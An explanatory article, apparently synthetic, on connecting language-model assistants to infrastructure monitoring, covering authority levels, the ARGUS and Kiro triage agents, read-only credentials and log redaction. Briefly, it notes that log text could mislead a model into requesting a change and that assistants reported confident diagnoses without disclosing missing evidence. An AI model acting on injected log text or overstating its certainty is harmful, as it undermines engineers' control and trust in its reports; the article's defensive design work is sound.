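# Language models in infrastructure monitoring: what an AI assistant can safely do with alert data

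## From a monitoring alert to an AI assistant

Infrastructure monitoring is the continuous measurement of the servers, networks and programs behind an online service. It helps the people who run the service notice problems early and find their source. Software takes the measurements, but until recently engineers did nearly all of the interpreting. They read graphs and log files and decided what to change.

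In the last few years, companies have begun to connect large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to their monitoring systems. Any language model connected this way counts as an assistant, whether it only explains an alert in plain English or also finds the cause and repairs the service. How much harm an assistant can do depends largely on what the company allows it to do, because a poor repair can break something that was working, while a poor explanation wastes some of an engineer's time.

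### Telemetry, alerts and the person on call

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such data, covers three kinds. Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as the error rate or the share of processor time in use. A log is a timestamped message from a program, such as one recording that a request for the home page started at 13:26:23. A trace follows a single request through every service that handles it. It consists of spans, one per piece of work, each with its own timing. The trace of a page load might have one span for the gateway that received the request, another for the backend and another for the database. Roughly speaking, a metric shows that something has changed, a trace shows where the time went, and a log may contain an error message that explains the change.

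Nobody can watch all of this, so teams write alert rules. *Alerting rules*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source monitoring program Prometheus, gives a typical example. The rule checks whether the average response time over the last five minutes is above 0.5 seconds. If it is, the alert becomes "pending". If the average is still above the limit at every check for the next ten minutes, the alert "fires". This wait prevents a brief spike from waking anyone. The rule also attaches a severity label, here "page", and can include a link to written instructions. A second program, Alertmanager, then groups related alerts, holds back repeats and sends the notification to the right place.

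A page is a message that demands immediate attention from the on-call engineer, the person responsible for responding to alerts at that hour. Less urgent alerts go to a ticket queue or an email list. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, warns that pages interrupt work or sleep, and that engineers who receive too many start to skim them. The team behind Bigtable, one of Google's storage systems, once had so many alerts that it often missed the few problems that affected users. It recovered by temporarily loosening its performance target and switching off the email alerts, which left time to fix the underlying faults.

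That target was a service-level objective, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines as a target level for the reliability of a service. A common objective is that 99.9% of requests must succeed. A service that must be up 99.9% of the year can be down for about nine hours in that year. An incident is a period in which the service misses its objective or is at real risk of missing it. Alerts and incidents do not match one to one, because an alert can be a false alarm and one bad incident can set off hundreds of alerts.

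Many alerts come with a runbook, which is written instructions for handling a known kind of alert or incident. Microsoft's engineers call theirs troubleshooting guides. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one from the company's email service. It directs the engineer to a dashboard, then to a table of errors, and then to the logs, but doesn't explain what to look for in the logs. The table of errors was a new feature, and the maintainers took a while to add it to the guide. Other runbooks go out of date in the same way. Runbooks also cover only problems somebody has seen before, and over one year, 163 of 653 incidents at the email service had a new category of cause.

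### A payment release with an unbounded cache

How far an alert can lie from its cause is easiest to see in an example. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey whose literature search ran to August 2026, use a payment service. ("AIOps" is the industry's name for applying AI to IT operations.)

A team releases a new version of the payment service. The new version keeps objects in a cache, an in-memory store for data the program is likely to need again, and nobody has limited the cache's size. The service runs normally at first. As memory fills up, the program spends more and more of its time on garbage collection, the routine that looks for memory it can free, but it finds little because the cache still holds every object. Payments start to stall. The checkout service, which calls the payment service, times out and retries. The retries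 add load to the already slow payment service, so response times rise further until the latency alert fires.

People who run large systems know both halves of this well. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* calls the first a "GC death spiral". Garbage collection takes processor time, which slows requests. More requests are then in progress at once, and they use more memory, which triggers more garbage collection. For the second, the chapter gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second, receives 10,100 and rejects 100. If the callers retry a second later, the server receives 10,200, then 10,300, and so on, although customer demand has not risen. The load grows even faster when several layers of software retry, because the attempts multiply. If three layers each make up to four attempts, one click can cause 64 attempts on a database.

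The slow responses that set off the alert are a symptom. The impact is the harm to users or the business, in this case abandoned orders. The root cause is the release with its unlimited cache. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted. This excludes the programmer's earlier oversight, because nobody on call could have done anything about it. Google's monitoring chapter instead defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way, and an incident may have several. By that definition, a missing test for memory growth would also count, and perhaps the eager retries would too.

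The on-call engineer is paged only about latency. Traffic is up, checkout is slow and errors are climbing, so the engineer could easily mistake the problem for a rush of customers and add servers, the obvious response to a rush. Google warns that an overloaded service has many secondary symptoms that can look like the root cause. Other data would provide evidence against a rush. A trace of a single checkout would show several calls to the payment service instead of one, and the memory metric would show a steady climb that began with the release. The most useful evidence is the deployment record, a list of changes that is not part of the telemetry. Google's standard advice in a cascading failure is to check recent changes and consider reverting them.

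Suppose the engineer restarts the payment service instead. The restart empties the memory, so garbage collection returns to normal, payments speed up and the alert clears. But the same release is still running, so the cache starts to fill again and the alert will return in hours or days. A restart is sometimes the right first move, and Google lists the garbage-collection spiral among the cases where it can help. The chapter also advises engineers to identify the source before restarting and to try the restart on a small part of the system, since a restarted server begins with an empty cache and may shift its load to other servers.

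A rollback removes the cause by reinstalling the previous version, which had no such cache. Even after a rollback, Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only once the service meets its objective again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state. Restart and rollback are both remediations, changes made to restore a service, and the latency graph may look much the same in the first ten minutes after either.

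### What a language model receives and returns

A language model takes in text and returns text. In the simplest arrangement, an engineer or a program gives the model an instruction ("explain this alert and suggest a cause"), the alert and perhaps some telemetry, and the model produces an answer. It cannot inspect the company's servers, so it can fill gaps in the input only from its general training, which is unlikely to include recent changes such as last night's deployment. Given only the latency alert, it could list plausible causes of a slow payment service but could not determine which one had occurred.

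Tool calls get around this. A tool call is a structured request by the model that other software carries out. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software around the model adds a list of tools to the input, with the name of each tool, what it does and which details it needs.
2. Instead of a final answer, the model returns a request in a fixed format, for instance for the payment service's memory use between 14:00 and 16:00.
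3. The surrounding software checks the request. If the request is valid and the assistant has permission, the software runs the query.
4. The software adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces either an answer or another request.

The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for offering tools and data to a language model, which lets different products share one format. Whatever the format, the model cannot access the database or server directly and only writes requests, which another program can carry out or reject. Zhao and colleagues sort tools by what they do to the system: read tools fetch data, test tools run health checks or approved experiments, and write tools change something. They recommend read tools as the default, with a broker between the model and the platform that checks each request, removes secrets and keeps a record.

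An assistant becomes an agent when it chooses its own next query or action based on earlier results. A fixed pipeline collects the same five measurements for every incident, passes them to the model and prints the answer. An agent investigating the payment incident might start with a trace and notice repeated calls to the payment service. It might then check that service's memory use, see it climbing, and only then ask what the team deployed that afternoon. If the trace had pointed to a slow database, the agent would have made different queries. Zhao and colleagues call a system agentic if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit goal, a record of the investigation that persists from step to step, repeated selection of observations or tools, and a decision, based on new evidence, to stop, escalate or act.

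### From incident titles to collected evidence

The first large test of language models in this role gave them no tools. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. They fine-tuned several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on past incidents, then had the models propose a cause and a fix for new ones. The input was only the title and summary written when someone opened the incident, which excluded hindsight but also nearly everything an engineer would look up.

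Scoring the answers was itself difficult. BLEU-4, a common automatic measure, counts the runs of words that a model's answer shares with the engineers' own text. For fixes, CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 6.02, ahead of 5.54 for the largest GPT-3 model, even though it gave only two different answers across 1,780 incidents. Stock phrases like "fix deployed to all regions" can score well because they overlap with many incident reports.

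The researchers interviewed 25 of the engineers who had resolved the incidents. On average, the engineers rated the correctness of CodeBERT's fixes at 1.52 out of 5, and the large GPT-3 model's at 3.04. Just over 70% rated the general usefulness of language models at 3, the middle of the scale, or higher, but only about 41% gave a 4 or 5. The interview method also favored the GPT models, because each engineer first picked the best of five suggestions and then rated that one. During a live incident, engineers don't yet know which suggestion is best. One engineer worried that a wrong suggestion could make an investigation longer.

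In one example that Ahmed and colleagues present as a success, a power loss had taken down machines in one region, and the engineers dealt with it by fixing a problem in another region on which the service depended. The model correctly proposed a data-centre outage as the cause, but its proposed fix was to restart the service.

RCACopilot, the Microsoft system that Chen and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024, is built on the premise that an alert alone contains too little information. Engineers write a "handler" for each type of alert, a sort of executable runbook that runs a set series of queries and branches on the results. When an alert fires, the handler gathers evidence before a language model receives the case. In one incident, the alert reported failed connections to a server and the error log recorded an unknown host, but neither showed the cause. The handler had also counted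 network sockets, and the count showed that the machine had run out of ports because a single process was holding 14,923 of its 15,276 sockets.

The model first condenses the evidence to about 120 words. The system then looks up similar past incidents and asks the model which of them has the same cause, if any. Similar also means recent, because Chen and colleagues found that 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. Their score for a pair of incidents is

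similarity = 1 / (1 + d) × e^(−0.3 t)

where d is the distance between numerical representations of the two incidents' evidence and t is the time between them. If t is in days, a gap of ten days cuts the score to about 5% of what it would have been on the same day. The model sees the five best matches, each from a different category.

The researchers held back a quarter of the 653 incidents for testing, and RCACopilot put 76.6% of these in the right category (a micro-F1 score of 0.766). With only the alert's type and scope as input, it scored 0.379. More text did not always help. RCACopilot scored 0.689 with the full evidence but without the summary, and 0.525 when the alert information was added to that evidence. GPT-4 scored 0.026 with the summary but no past incidents to compare, probably in part because it could not guess Microsoft's in-house category names.

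These figures come from a single email service, and predicting an incident's category does not fully diagnose it. The macro-F1 score, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, was only 0.533. For one incident of a kind it had not seen before, the system created the label "I/O Bottleneck", where the engineers later settled on "DiskFull". Chen and colleagues regard the two as closely aligned. In the terms of the payment example, though, the first is a symptom and the second is the cause, so an engineer given the system's label would still have had to find out that the disk was full. The data collection part of the system, which contains no language model, has been in practical use for longer. More than 30 Microsoft teams have used it, for over four years.

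### Five levels of authority

RCACopilot had far better evidence than the models of Ahmed and colleagues, but no more power over the service. Zhao and colleagues separate evidence from power with a scale of authority, which grades a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision.

| Level | What the assistant does | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores, classifies or ranks data that someone supplies | Ranks the payment service above checkout as the likelier origin |
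| L1, copilot | Summarises, explains and recommends | Reads the alert and a memory graph, suggests the new release as the cause and recommends a rollback |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses and runs its own queries, but changes nothing | Works through traces, memory use and the deployment record, then names the release; an engineer rolls it back |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepares a specific change and carries it out once a person approves | Drafts the rollback, shows what it would change, and runs it after the engineer agrees |
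| L4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and carries out reversible changes that people approved in advance | Rolls back the release by itself, checks that payments recover, and pages an engineer if they do not |

Both early Microsoft systems are L1. RCACopilot runs queries, but engineers set them in advance and the model can't change them. The step to L2 matters even though neither level changes production systems. If an engineer thinks the rush of customers is the cause and gives an L1 assistant the traffic graphs, the assistant can use only those graphs. An L2 assistant can also fetch the memory metric. Zhao and colleagues therefore want limits on how many queries it may run, a record of them, and a rule for when to stop.

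L3 is the first level at which the assistant has write access, the permission to change a production system. A person still decides on each change during the incident, with a preview and a way to undo it. At L4, people approve a whole class of changes in advance, and the assistant can then make them when nobody is present. The survey's minimum conditions for L4 are therefore stricter: tight limits on the permitted actions, a trial on a small part of the system first, a check that the service has recovered, and a switch that turns off all the automation.

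The list of permitted actions needs at least as much thought as the diagnosis. A cautious team might approve restarts in advance because they seem mild, and leave rollbacks to humans. In the payment incident, an assistant with that list would restart the service, see latency recover and close the alert. It would do the same the next night, and the faulty release could stay in production for weeks without anyone getting a page.

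The levels describe what the assistant has access to do, not how capable its model is. Even the best model available is an L1 copilot if it can only read what an engineer gives it and write back, whereas a crude program that restarts a server whenever memory runs low has write access with no understanding. Upgrading the model does not change the level, but giving it an account that can deploy software may raise it. Instructing the model to leave production alone does not have the same effect as removing its permission, because the surrounding software will still carry out a deployment request if the model makes one.

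The levels in the survey record what a system did when someone evaluated it, so an assistant that only read logs in its tests is rated L2 even if its account could have done more. It therefore helps to look at permissions directly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), another survey, defines each level of its own scale by three lists: the read tools the assistant may use, the write tools it may use, and the checks it cannot bypass, such as an approval or an automatic test of the change. It also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. Under that definition, a company can work out its assistant's authority from the assistant's access settings before the first incident.

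Zhao and colleagues include the same restriction in their formal description of an agent. At each step the agent may query, test, act, escalate or stop, but it may take only actions from a set allowed without a new human decision. Further evidence cannot add the rollback to this set, even if it makes the agent more certain that the payment release is at fault.

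## ARGUS: connecting a language model to monitoring tools

ARGUS is an assistant that investigates alerts but cannot change the system it investigates, which puts it at L2. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe building it in Gothenburg with a company that chose to stay anonymous. It is a good first example because it uses ordinary parts: a commercial language model, a chat channel and monitoring tools that many companies already run.

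The company uses Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts them when they fail. Each copy of a program runs in a unit called a pod. Prometheus collects the metrics and checks the alert rules. In Grafana, engineers can search and graph monitoring data from many databases, including Loki, which stores the company's logs.

### From the alert to the brief

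Suppose the payment service with the unlimited cache runs on this cluster. When the latency alert fires, it appears in the company's incident channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. A small application puts the message in a queue for ARGUS, so the investigation starts automatically.

ARGUS first adds background to the alert. It looks for up to three runbooks that share keywords with the alert, up to three similar incidents from a collection of ten, and notes on the affected subsystem. Kubernetes alerts use similar words whatever the fault, so ARGUS applies a strict similarity threshold to keep out misleading matches. If a search finds nothing, the prompt contains the words "(none available)", which makes the model less likely to invent the missing information.

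ARGUS gets live evidence through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). Earlier assistants needed custom connections, such as the handlers in RCACopilot. With MCP, a company runs a small program called a server in front of each data source. The server accepts requests in a standard format and passes them to the source, so the company can add a source without changing ARGUS's code or prompt.

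ARGUS used three servers in its tests. The Kubernetes server can list pods and read their logs, recent events and deployment settings. The Grafana server runs queries on Prometheus and Loki. The third covers NATS, the company's messaging system. The researchers had also set up a server for GitLab, a platform for storing and deploying code, but left it turned off.

To check the payment service's memory, the model would pick a tool from the Grafana server's list and produce a request roughly like this one:

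```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_prometheus",
    "arguments": {
      "datasourceUid": "prometheus-prod",
      "expr": "container_memory_working_set_bytes{namespace='payments'}",
      "startTime": "now-2h",
      "endTime": "now"
    }
  }
}
```

The long expression is in PromQL, the query language of Prometheus. ARGUS can fill in routine arguments, such as the data source, so the model doesn't have to look them up. The Grafana server runs the query under its own account and returns the measurements as text. If an argument is wrong, such as a date in the wrong format, the server can return an explanation, and the model can correct and resend the request.

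The model then uses the result to choose its next query. Its instructions tell it to start with Kubernetes events when a pod is in trouble, cite retrieved evidence for every claim, and write "Unknown" where it has none. ARGUS also enforces a minimum evidence requirement in ordinary code. For a pod that keeps crashing, it rejects any report submitted before the model has retrieved both the pod's state and its logs, though the model can still misinterpret them.

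The engineer sees the result as a reply under the original alert. It opens with a title, a severity and a plain explanation of the alert, followed by the root cause and the evidence, with each item labeled with its source. Recommended fixes and a confidence label come next, and a collapsed section at the end lists which queries succeeded. Four of the six engineers the researchers interviewed found this too dense to read during an incident and wanted a summary of one or two sentences at the top.

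### Read-only by credential

Every live query passes through a server that holds the credentials for the platform behind it, so the server is a natural place to enforce limits. It can leave out any tool that makes changes. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also requires servers to check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what they return. Since July 2026, each web request has included the tool's name in a header. A gateway between model and server can therefore allow or block a tool without reading the rest of the request, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) release post.

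The credentials are a second barrier. ARGUS's Kubernetes server uses an account with a read-only role, so Kubernetes would reject a restart even if someone had exposed a restart tool by mistake.

An instruction such as "do not change anything" only makes the model less likely to request a change. The model might decide that deleting a stuck pod doesn't count as a change because Kubernetes will replace it, or text in a log might mislead it into requesting one. If the model's account is read-only, Kubernetes denies the request whatever the reason for it. One of the ARGUS tests happened to show account permissions blocking requests. The model requested data about a machine four times, and Kubernetes denied all four requests because the account had no permission to read that data.

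MCP also lets a server label a tool as read-only, but the label is only a hint. The maintainers warn in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post that a server could put this label on a tool that deletes files. A client may skip its confirmation step for tools with this label, so a mislabeled tool could run without confirmation. The maintainers advise developers to rely on deterministic controls, such as permissions and network rules, for guarantees.

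The settings of Grafana's own MCP server largely determine what an assistant can change. According to the server's manual, its standard tools can edit dashboards, delete alert rules and silence alerts, and an operator has to start the server in read-only mode to remove them. A query tool may also be able to change data. PromQL can only read data, but SQL, the common database language, can also change it, and Grafana's optional SQL tool passes on any command it receives. A command to delete a table would work if the database account allowed it. Read-only mode therefore removes the SQL tool too, although another option restores it.

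According to Grafana's introduction to the server, operators can either set fine-grained permissions or use the built-in Editor role, which is quicker to set up and gives broad write access. If a team uses the Editor role and keeps the standard tools, an assistant meant to explain alerts might also be able to silence them.

### Ten faults, one run each

Senja and colleagues tested ARGUS by injecting ten faults into a test cluster modelled on the company's development environment. The language model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two raters scored each report, and an on-call engineer at the company reviewed the scores and settled disagreements. For full marks, the diagnosis had to name the specific fault, such as the exact setting that was wrong, and support every claim with retrieved evidence, and the fix had to be concrete enough to carry out as written.

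The last column below shows the confidence label that each run's results would receive under ARGUS's published rules. It was not part of the scoring.

| Alert or fault | Successful tool calls | Diagnosis | Evidence | Fix | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High error rate | 20 of 20 | Partly | Partly | Not met | Very high |
| Missing copies: image version does not exist | 2 of 2 | Fully | Fully | Not met | Very high |
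| Missing copies: health check always fails | 3 of 3 | Fully | Fully | Fully | Very high |
| Missing copies: invalid command | 5 of 5 | Fully | Fully | Fully | Very high |
| Automatic scaling at its limit | 4 of 4 | Fully | Fully | Fully | Very high |
| Failed scheduled job | 10 of 10 | Fully | Fully | Fully | Very high |
| Machine not responding | 7 of 11 | Fully | Partly | Fully | High |
| Storage filling up | 7 of 8 | Fully | Fully | Fully | High |
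| Pod crashing repeatedly | 6 of 6 | Partly | Fully | Partly | Very high |
| Messaging data out of step | 11 of 13 | Fully | Partly | Fully | High |

The researchers credited ARGUS with naming the correct root cause in all ten cases. Under the stricter scores, eight diagnoses were full and two were partial. In the crashing pod case, ARGUS found the pod but missed a reference to a configuration object, so an engineer would still have had work to do.

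The three alerts about missing copies are the best evidence that the live data mattered. They had the same name but different causes, and ARGUS told them apart, which it could not have done reliably from the alert alone. ARGUS also recovered well from its seven failed queries, all of which failed because of missing permissions or credentials. For the unresponsive machine, it found the cause through events and metrics instead.

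The fixes were less reliable. For the high error rate, ARGUS recommended general connection checks that would not have addressed the problem it had diagnosed. For the missing image, it proposed a command for Amazon's image registry, although the image came from Docker Hub. The engineer who reviewed the scores also lowered four for which both raters had given full marks.

The confidence label is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is correct. ARGUS computes it from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of background sources it found. The researchers had dropped the model's own confidence rating because it varied between runs of the same fault. Under the new rules, ARGUS rated both partial diagnoses "Very high" but rated the three cases with failed queries only "High", although all three had full diagnoses. A reader under pressure could easily mistake the label for the chance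 that the diagnosis is right. One engineer warned that high confidence too early could send the team in the wrong direction.

All six engineers relied on the diagnosis for their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it." The engineers estimated savings of 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar messaging problems and two to five minutes on routine ones. These are impressions from people judging a tool developed in their own company. Senja and colleagues did not time any investigations, report the cost or speed of ARGUS, or run another system on the same faults.

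In one real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because Kubernetes could not download a program image, but it did not identify why the image was missing. An automatic clean-up policy in Amazon's registry had deleted it. ARGUS had no connection to Amazon's cloud services, so it could not access the policy, and its report did not indicate that it was incomplete. The ten tests had not exposed this gap because their causes had all left traces in data that ARGUS could reach.

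A test of this size can't establish an error rate, though it can show that the approach is feasible. An assistant that failed on one incident in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. Real incidents may also differ from the injected faults, which were mostly configuration errors and included few resource problems like the payment service's memory leak.

Another weakness is that each test was run only once. Senja and colleagues believe that results vary little between runs, but Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriFleetRCA*, found otherwise in a similar system. They repeated each fault five times and removed the randomness from the model's choice of words. The answers still varied, because the model had slightly different log lines and events available each time.

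### Confidential data in logs

*How to Build Your Own AI SRE from Scratch* (Neumann, 2026), a tutorial from the monitoring company Bronto, tells readers that a read-only agent cannot harm their system. Read-only credentials do prevent accidental deletions, but the agent still copies data and uses computing power.

A company that uses a commercial model sends an outside provider everything the tools return. Oracle's *Event-driven, read-only RCA with OpenClaw and OCI Generative AI*, a reference design without measured results, warns that production logs can contain passwords, customer information and database connection strings. In ARGUS, a customer's details in a log line could reach the model's provider, and could then appear in Slack if the model quoted the line as evidence.

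Redaction removes such material before it reaches the model. Oracle's design strips out credentials, connection strings and customer data, and never collects Kubernetes Secrets or ConfigMaps, which hold passwords and settings. The sample script does not include the redaction, so users have to add it. The script also saves the full definition of each pod, including any password a developer typed directly into the pod's settings.

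Oracle's own demonstration shows how redaction can limit diagnosis. A checkout program stops because a setting called PAYMENT_DB_URL is missing. The log includes the setting's name, so the model can tell that it is missing. If someone had misspelled the name in a ConfigMap, the model could not find the error. If the setting existed but pointed to the wrong database, redacting the whole connection string would remove the best clue. Hiding only the password and keeping the database's address would preserve more evidence but reveal some internal names.

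Scoped credentials keep data out of reach. Oracle's collector can read only one namespace, a named compartment of the cluster. Grafana's server can restrict an assistant to particular data sources, or add a filter to every Loki query that excludes certain logs.

Patel and colleagues measured how much a narrow view can matter, though they varied the evidence they collected, not the account's permissions. One of their four faults was a network policy that blocked all outgoing traffic from a namespace. The model found the cause in two of five runs with evidence from a single pod, three with evidence from the namespace, and all five with evidence from the whole cluster. Scope made almost no difference for the other faults. Oracle's sample role doesn't include permission to read network policies, so an assistant using it could see the failed connections but not the rule that blocked them.

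A model can report high confidence even when evidence is missing. An early version of TriFleetRCA often failed to collect the field that records why a container last stopped. When a container had run out of memory, the model answered that it was in a crash loop, with a stated confidence of 0.8. The crash loop was a symptom of the memory problem, and the answer didn't indicate that any data was missing.

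*From Slack to Diagnosis* (Ben Ghezail, 2026) describes a support bot at the car marketplace AutoScout24 that discloses such gaps. The bot reads Kubernetes through temporary, read-only credentials, but compliance rules bar it from some clusters. For these, it uses Grafana and the deployment history, and tells users that pod data is unavailable and why. A similar notice about Amazon's registry would have helped the engineers using ARGUS.

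When data does reach a provider, the company needs to know from its contract how long the provider stores inputs, who may read them and whether it trains models on them. The company also has to manage its own copies. Oracle's design keeps reports in private storage with an expiry date and sends only a cleaned summary to chat or email. Deleting data early limits what a leak can expose, but an engineer who later doubts a diagnosis may be unable to check the logs behind it.

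A self-hosted model avoids the outside provider. Patel and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-14B, a model with freely available weights, on one workstation graphics card with no external calls. It identified 85% to 95% of the injected faults, depending on the scope, in a median of 1.6 seconds. The researchers had widened their automatic scoring rules after reading the answers, which changed 19 of 100 scores.

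The drawback was that the model received much less evidence, only the 25 log lines and events that ranked highest, whereas the model in ARGUS can accept up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once. In all 25 runs with the network policy, including those with the right diagnosis, the model cited the wrong evidence. An engineer following the citations would have looked at the affected pod instead of the policy. The two systems were tested on different faults, so their scores don't show how much accuracy a company would lose by moving from one kind of model to the other.

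### Queries during an incident

The monitoring company Honeycomb said in the Model Context Protocol's release post that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. During an incident, an agent's searches compete with the engineers' searches for the monitoring system's capacity. If the agent can query the production database, its queries also compete with customers' requests, as the retries did in the payment example.

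ARGUS limits the number of tool calls at each step of an investigation and in total. It returns the earlier result when the model repeats a query, and it temporarily stops calling a server that keeps failing. Oracle's design also limits how often an investigation starts, so a pod restarting every minute does not trigger a new analysis each time.

A cap on the number of queries does not limit their size, and Grafana warns that a single broad log search can scan terabytes. Grafana's server can estimate the size in advance and reject any search above 100 GiB or longer than 24 hours, but this protection is off by default. The server returns at most 100 log lines per call unless an operator changes the setting, but this limits how much the model has to read more than how much Loki has to search.

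The choice of lines matters because the model can read only a few. Patel and colleagues collapsed near-identical lines before choosing the 25 to include, which raised the share of correct diagnoses from 75% to 90% and barely changed the length of the prompt.

Limits on the time range of each search are harder to work around. If the payment service's cache took three days to fill, an agent limited to 24 hours of logs per search would have to go through them one day at a time, and could run out of calls before it reached the day of the release. ARGUS records when this happens, but in the section of its report that is collapsed by default.

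## Kiro's on-call team: an assistant that investigates alarms with read-only access

Researchers tested ARGUS on ten faults they had planted. At Amazon, the engineers who build Kiro, an AI coding tool, use a similar assistant to investigate real alarms, and it completes about 250 investigations a month. Somarouthu (2026), a member of the team, describes the system in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*.

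Kiro's customers send requests to language models from a code editor, a command line, a website or a phone. The team runs the service that carries each request to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer. The service covers many models in several regions, with separate alarms for failed requests, slow answers, throttling and other problems. When an alarm fires, someone has to triage it by working out whether the problem is real, what broke and which customers it affects. A dip in availability might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm. The evidence for each is stored in a different place, and retrieving it often takes a different query language.

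### A dispatcher, 107 playbooks and an archive

The team wrote little new software for the assistant. The agent is Kiro's command-line tool, the same one Amazon ships to customers, and engineers configure it with plain text files that they review like code. When an alarm opens a ticket, a program called the dispatcher starts one agent session for that ticket. The session connects through MCP to logs, tickets, deployment pipelines, code review, Slack and the team's AWS accounts. The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts.

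A large outage can set off many alarms at once, and so start many sessions. If ten sessions traced their alarms to the same faulty service, they could send ten identical tickets to the team that runs it. To prevent this, the sessions share a record of escalations. A session can add an entry only if no other session has already added one for the same incident, so the team gets only one ticket.

Each of the 107 playbooks, which the team calls skills, covers one situation. The agent starts with only an index, then opens the playbook that matches its ticket. Somarouthu writes that putting every runbook into the prompt stops working at about the tenth, because the prompt fills up with instructions for alarms that have not fired. A few facts are always loaded, and hundreds of past investigations are stored in a searchable archive. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long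 investigations most often fail because the model runs out of room.

The arrangement relies on the agent picking the right playbook from the index. If it picked a playbook about traffic surges for the latency alert in the payment incident, it would start with instructions for the wrong problem.

The strongest model available leads each investigation and hands the bulk searching to cheaper, faster ones. When a judgment is ambiguous, the agent asks models from three providers in parallel and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since models given the same incomplete data can make the same mistake. For example, three models given only the traffic graphs from the payment incident could easily all attribute the traffic to a rush of customers.

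### The alarm at 2:33 AM

At 2:33 AM Pacific time on a Sunday, an availability alarm fired for one of the newest and most capable models Kiro offers. Answers were stalling partway through. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and the dispatcher started a session.

The team's timeline divides the investigation into five stages, in which the agent established what the alarm covered, measured the failures, sorted them by type, tested the possible explanations and wrote up the result. Its diagnosis reached the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. The agent reported that answers were stalling without an error message, that customers were affected, and that the cause was either a bug in production or the way capacity was scaling. It also recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query behind it.

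Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but its diagnosis still included both a bug and a capacity problem. A bug needs a code change, while a capacity problem needs more servers or a larger quota, possibly from another team. The on-call engineer had to read the brief, weigh the two and reply with a single sentence. Somarouthu gives two versions of that reply, "file the escalation" and "address the production bug".

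That takes little typing, but it is a fairly large decision, and the engineer makes it at an hour when automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, is hard to resist. The links let the engineer check the one or two claims the decision depends on without repeating the whole investigation. The median investigation takes 13.6 minutes, so this one was typical. Both figures are times to a diagnosis, and recovery comes later.

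Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. Somarouthu argues that reads are safe and that the team can put a gate, such as an approval, in front of the rest. The other 3.1% could include several actions described in the account, where the agent posts its findings on tickets, files tickets with other teams, corrects documentation, saves lessons and drafts playbooks. None of these directly changes the service that customers use, though a ticket to another team may wake somebody up.

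A percentage of calls is a poor measure of risk, because one call that started a bad deployment could do more damage than thousands of ticket comments while barely changing the percentage. Somarouthu's list of connected tools marks only the AWS accounts as read-only. Deployment pipelines usually have their own credentials, so an agent with permission to start one could change production without write access to any AWS account. Anyone copying the design should check the pipeline connection first.

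As described, the system is at L2. The agent can't change the AWS accounts it inspects, and an engineer handles the response to its diagnosis. The agent can draft new playbooks, but an engineer must review them.

### Testing one explanation at a time

Somarouthu describes good triage as knowing which five of five hundred questions to ask first. An investigator does this by forming a hypothesis, working out what else would have to be true if it were correct, and running the query most likely to prove it wrong.

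A week before the 2:33 alarm, another new model had begun to fail in what looked like a model-wide shortage of capacity. The team divides its service into cells, isolated copies that each handle part of the traffic, and a general shortage should cause errors in all of them. With ten equally busy cells, for instance, any two would have about 20% of the errors. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that two cells accounted for 96.5%. (Somarouthu adds that the other cells had none, so presumably the agent could not match the remaining 3.5%.) That ruled out a general shortage. The agent then checked whether some cells had smaller quotas than others, again with read-only credentials, and this exposed a bug in a service Kiro depends on.

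In the payment incident, the same method might go like this:

| Hypothesis | What else should be true | What the agent would find |
|---|---|---|
| A rush of customers | More customers are checking out, and each checkout calls the payment service once | The number of customers is normal, and each checkout calls the payment service several times |
| A slow database | Traces show most of the delay in the database | Most of the delay is in the payment program |
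| A fault in the new release | Memory use began to climb when the team deployed it | Memory use began to climb when the team deployed it |

An alternative is to collect everything that might matter and ask a model to summarise it. The monitoring company Datadog tried this in an early version of its investigation agent, Bits AI SRE. (An SRE, or site reliability engineer, keeps services running.) *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, by Shan and Ratchford, describes an incident in which this approach went wrong. The alert concerned Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. Programs that read from Kafka regularly commit, or record how far they have read. Commits had become slow, so these programs were falling behind.

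The early agent made 12 tool calls across logs, traces and metrics. One found the slow commits that were the actual root cause, while others returned alarming but irrelevant material, including critical errors in another service. The model received all the results in one prompt and named a more dramatic but incorrect cause.

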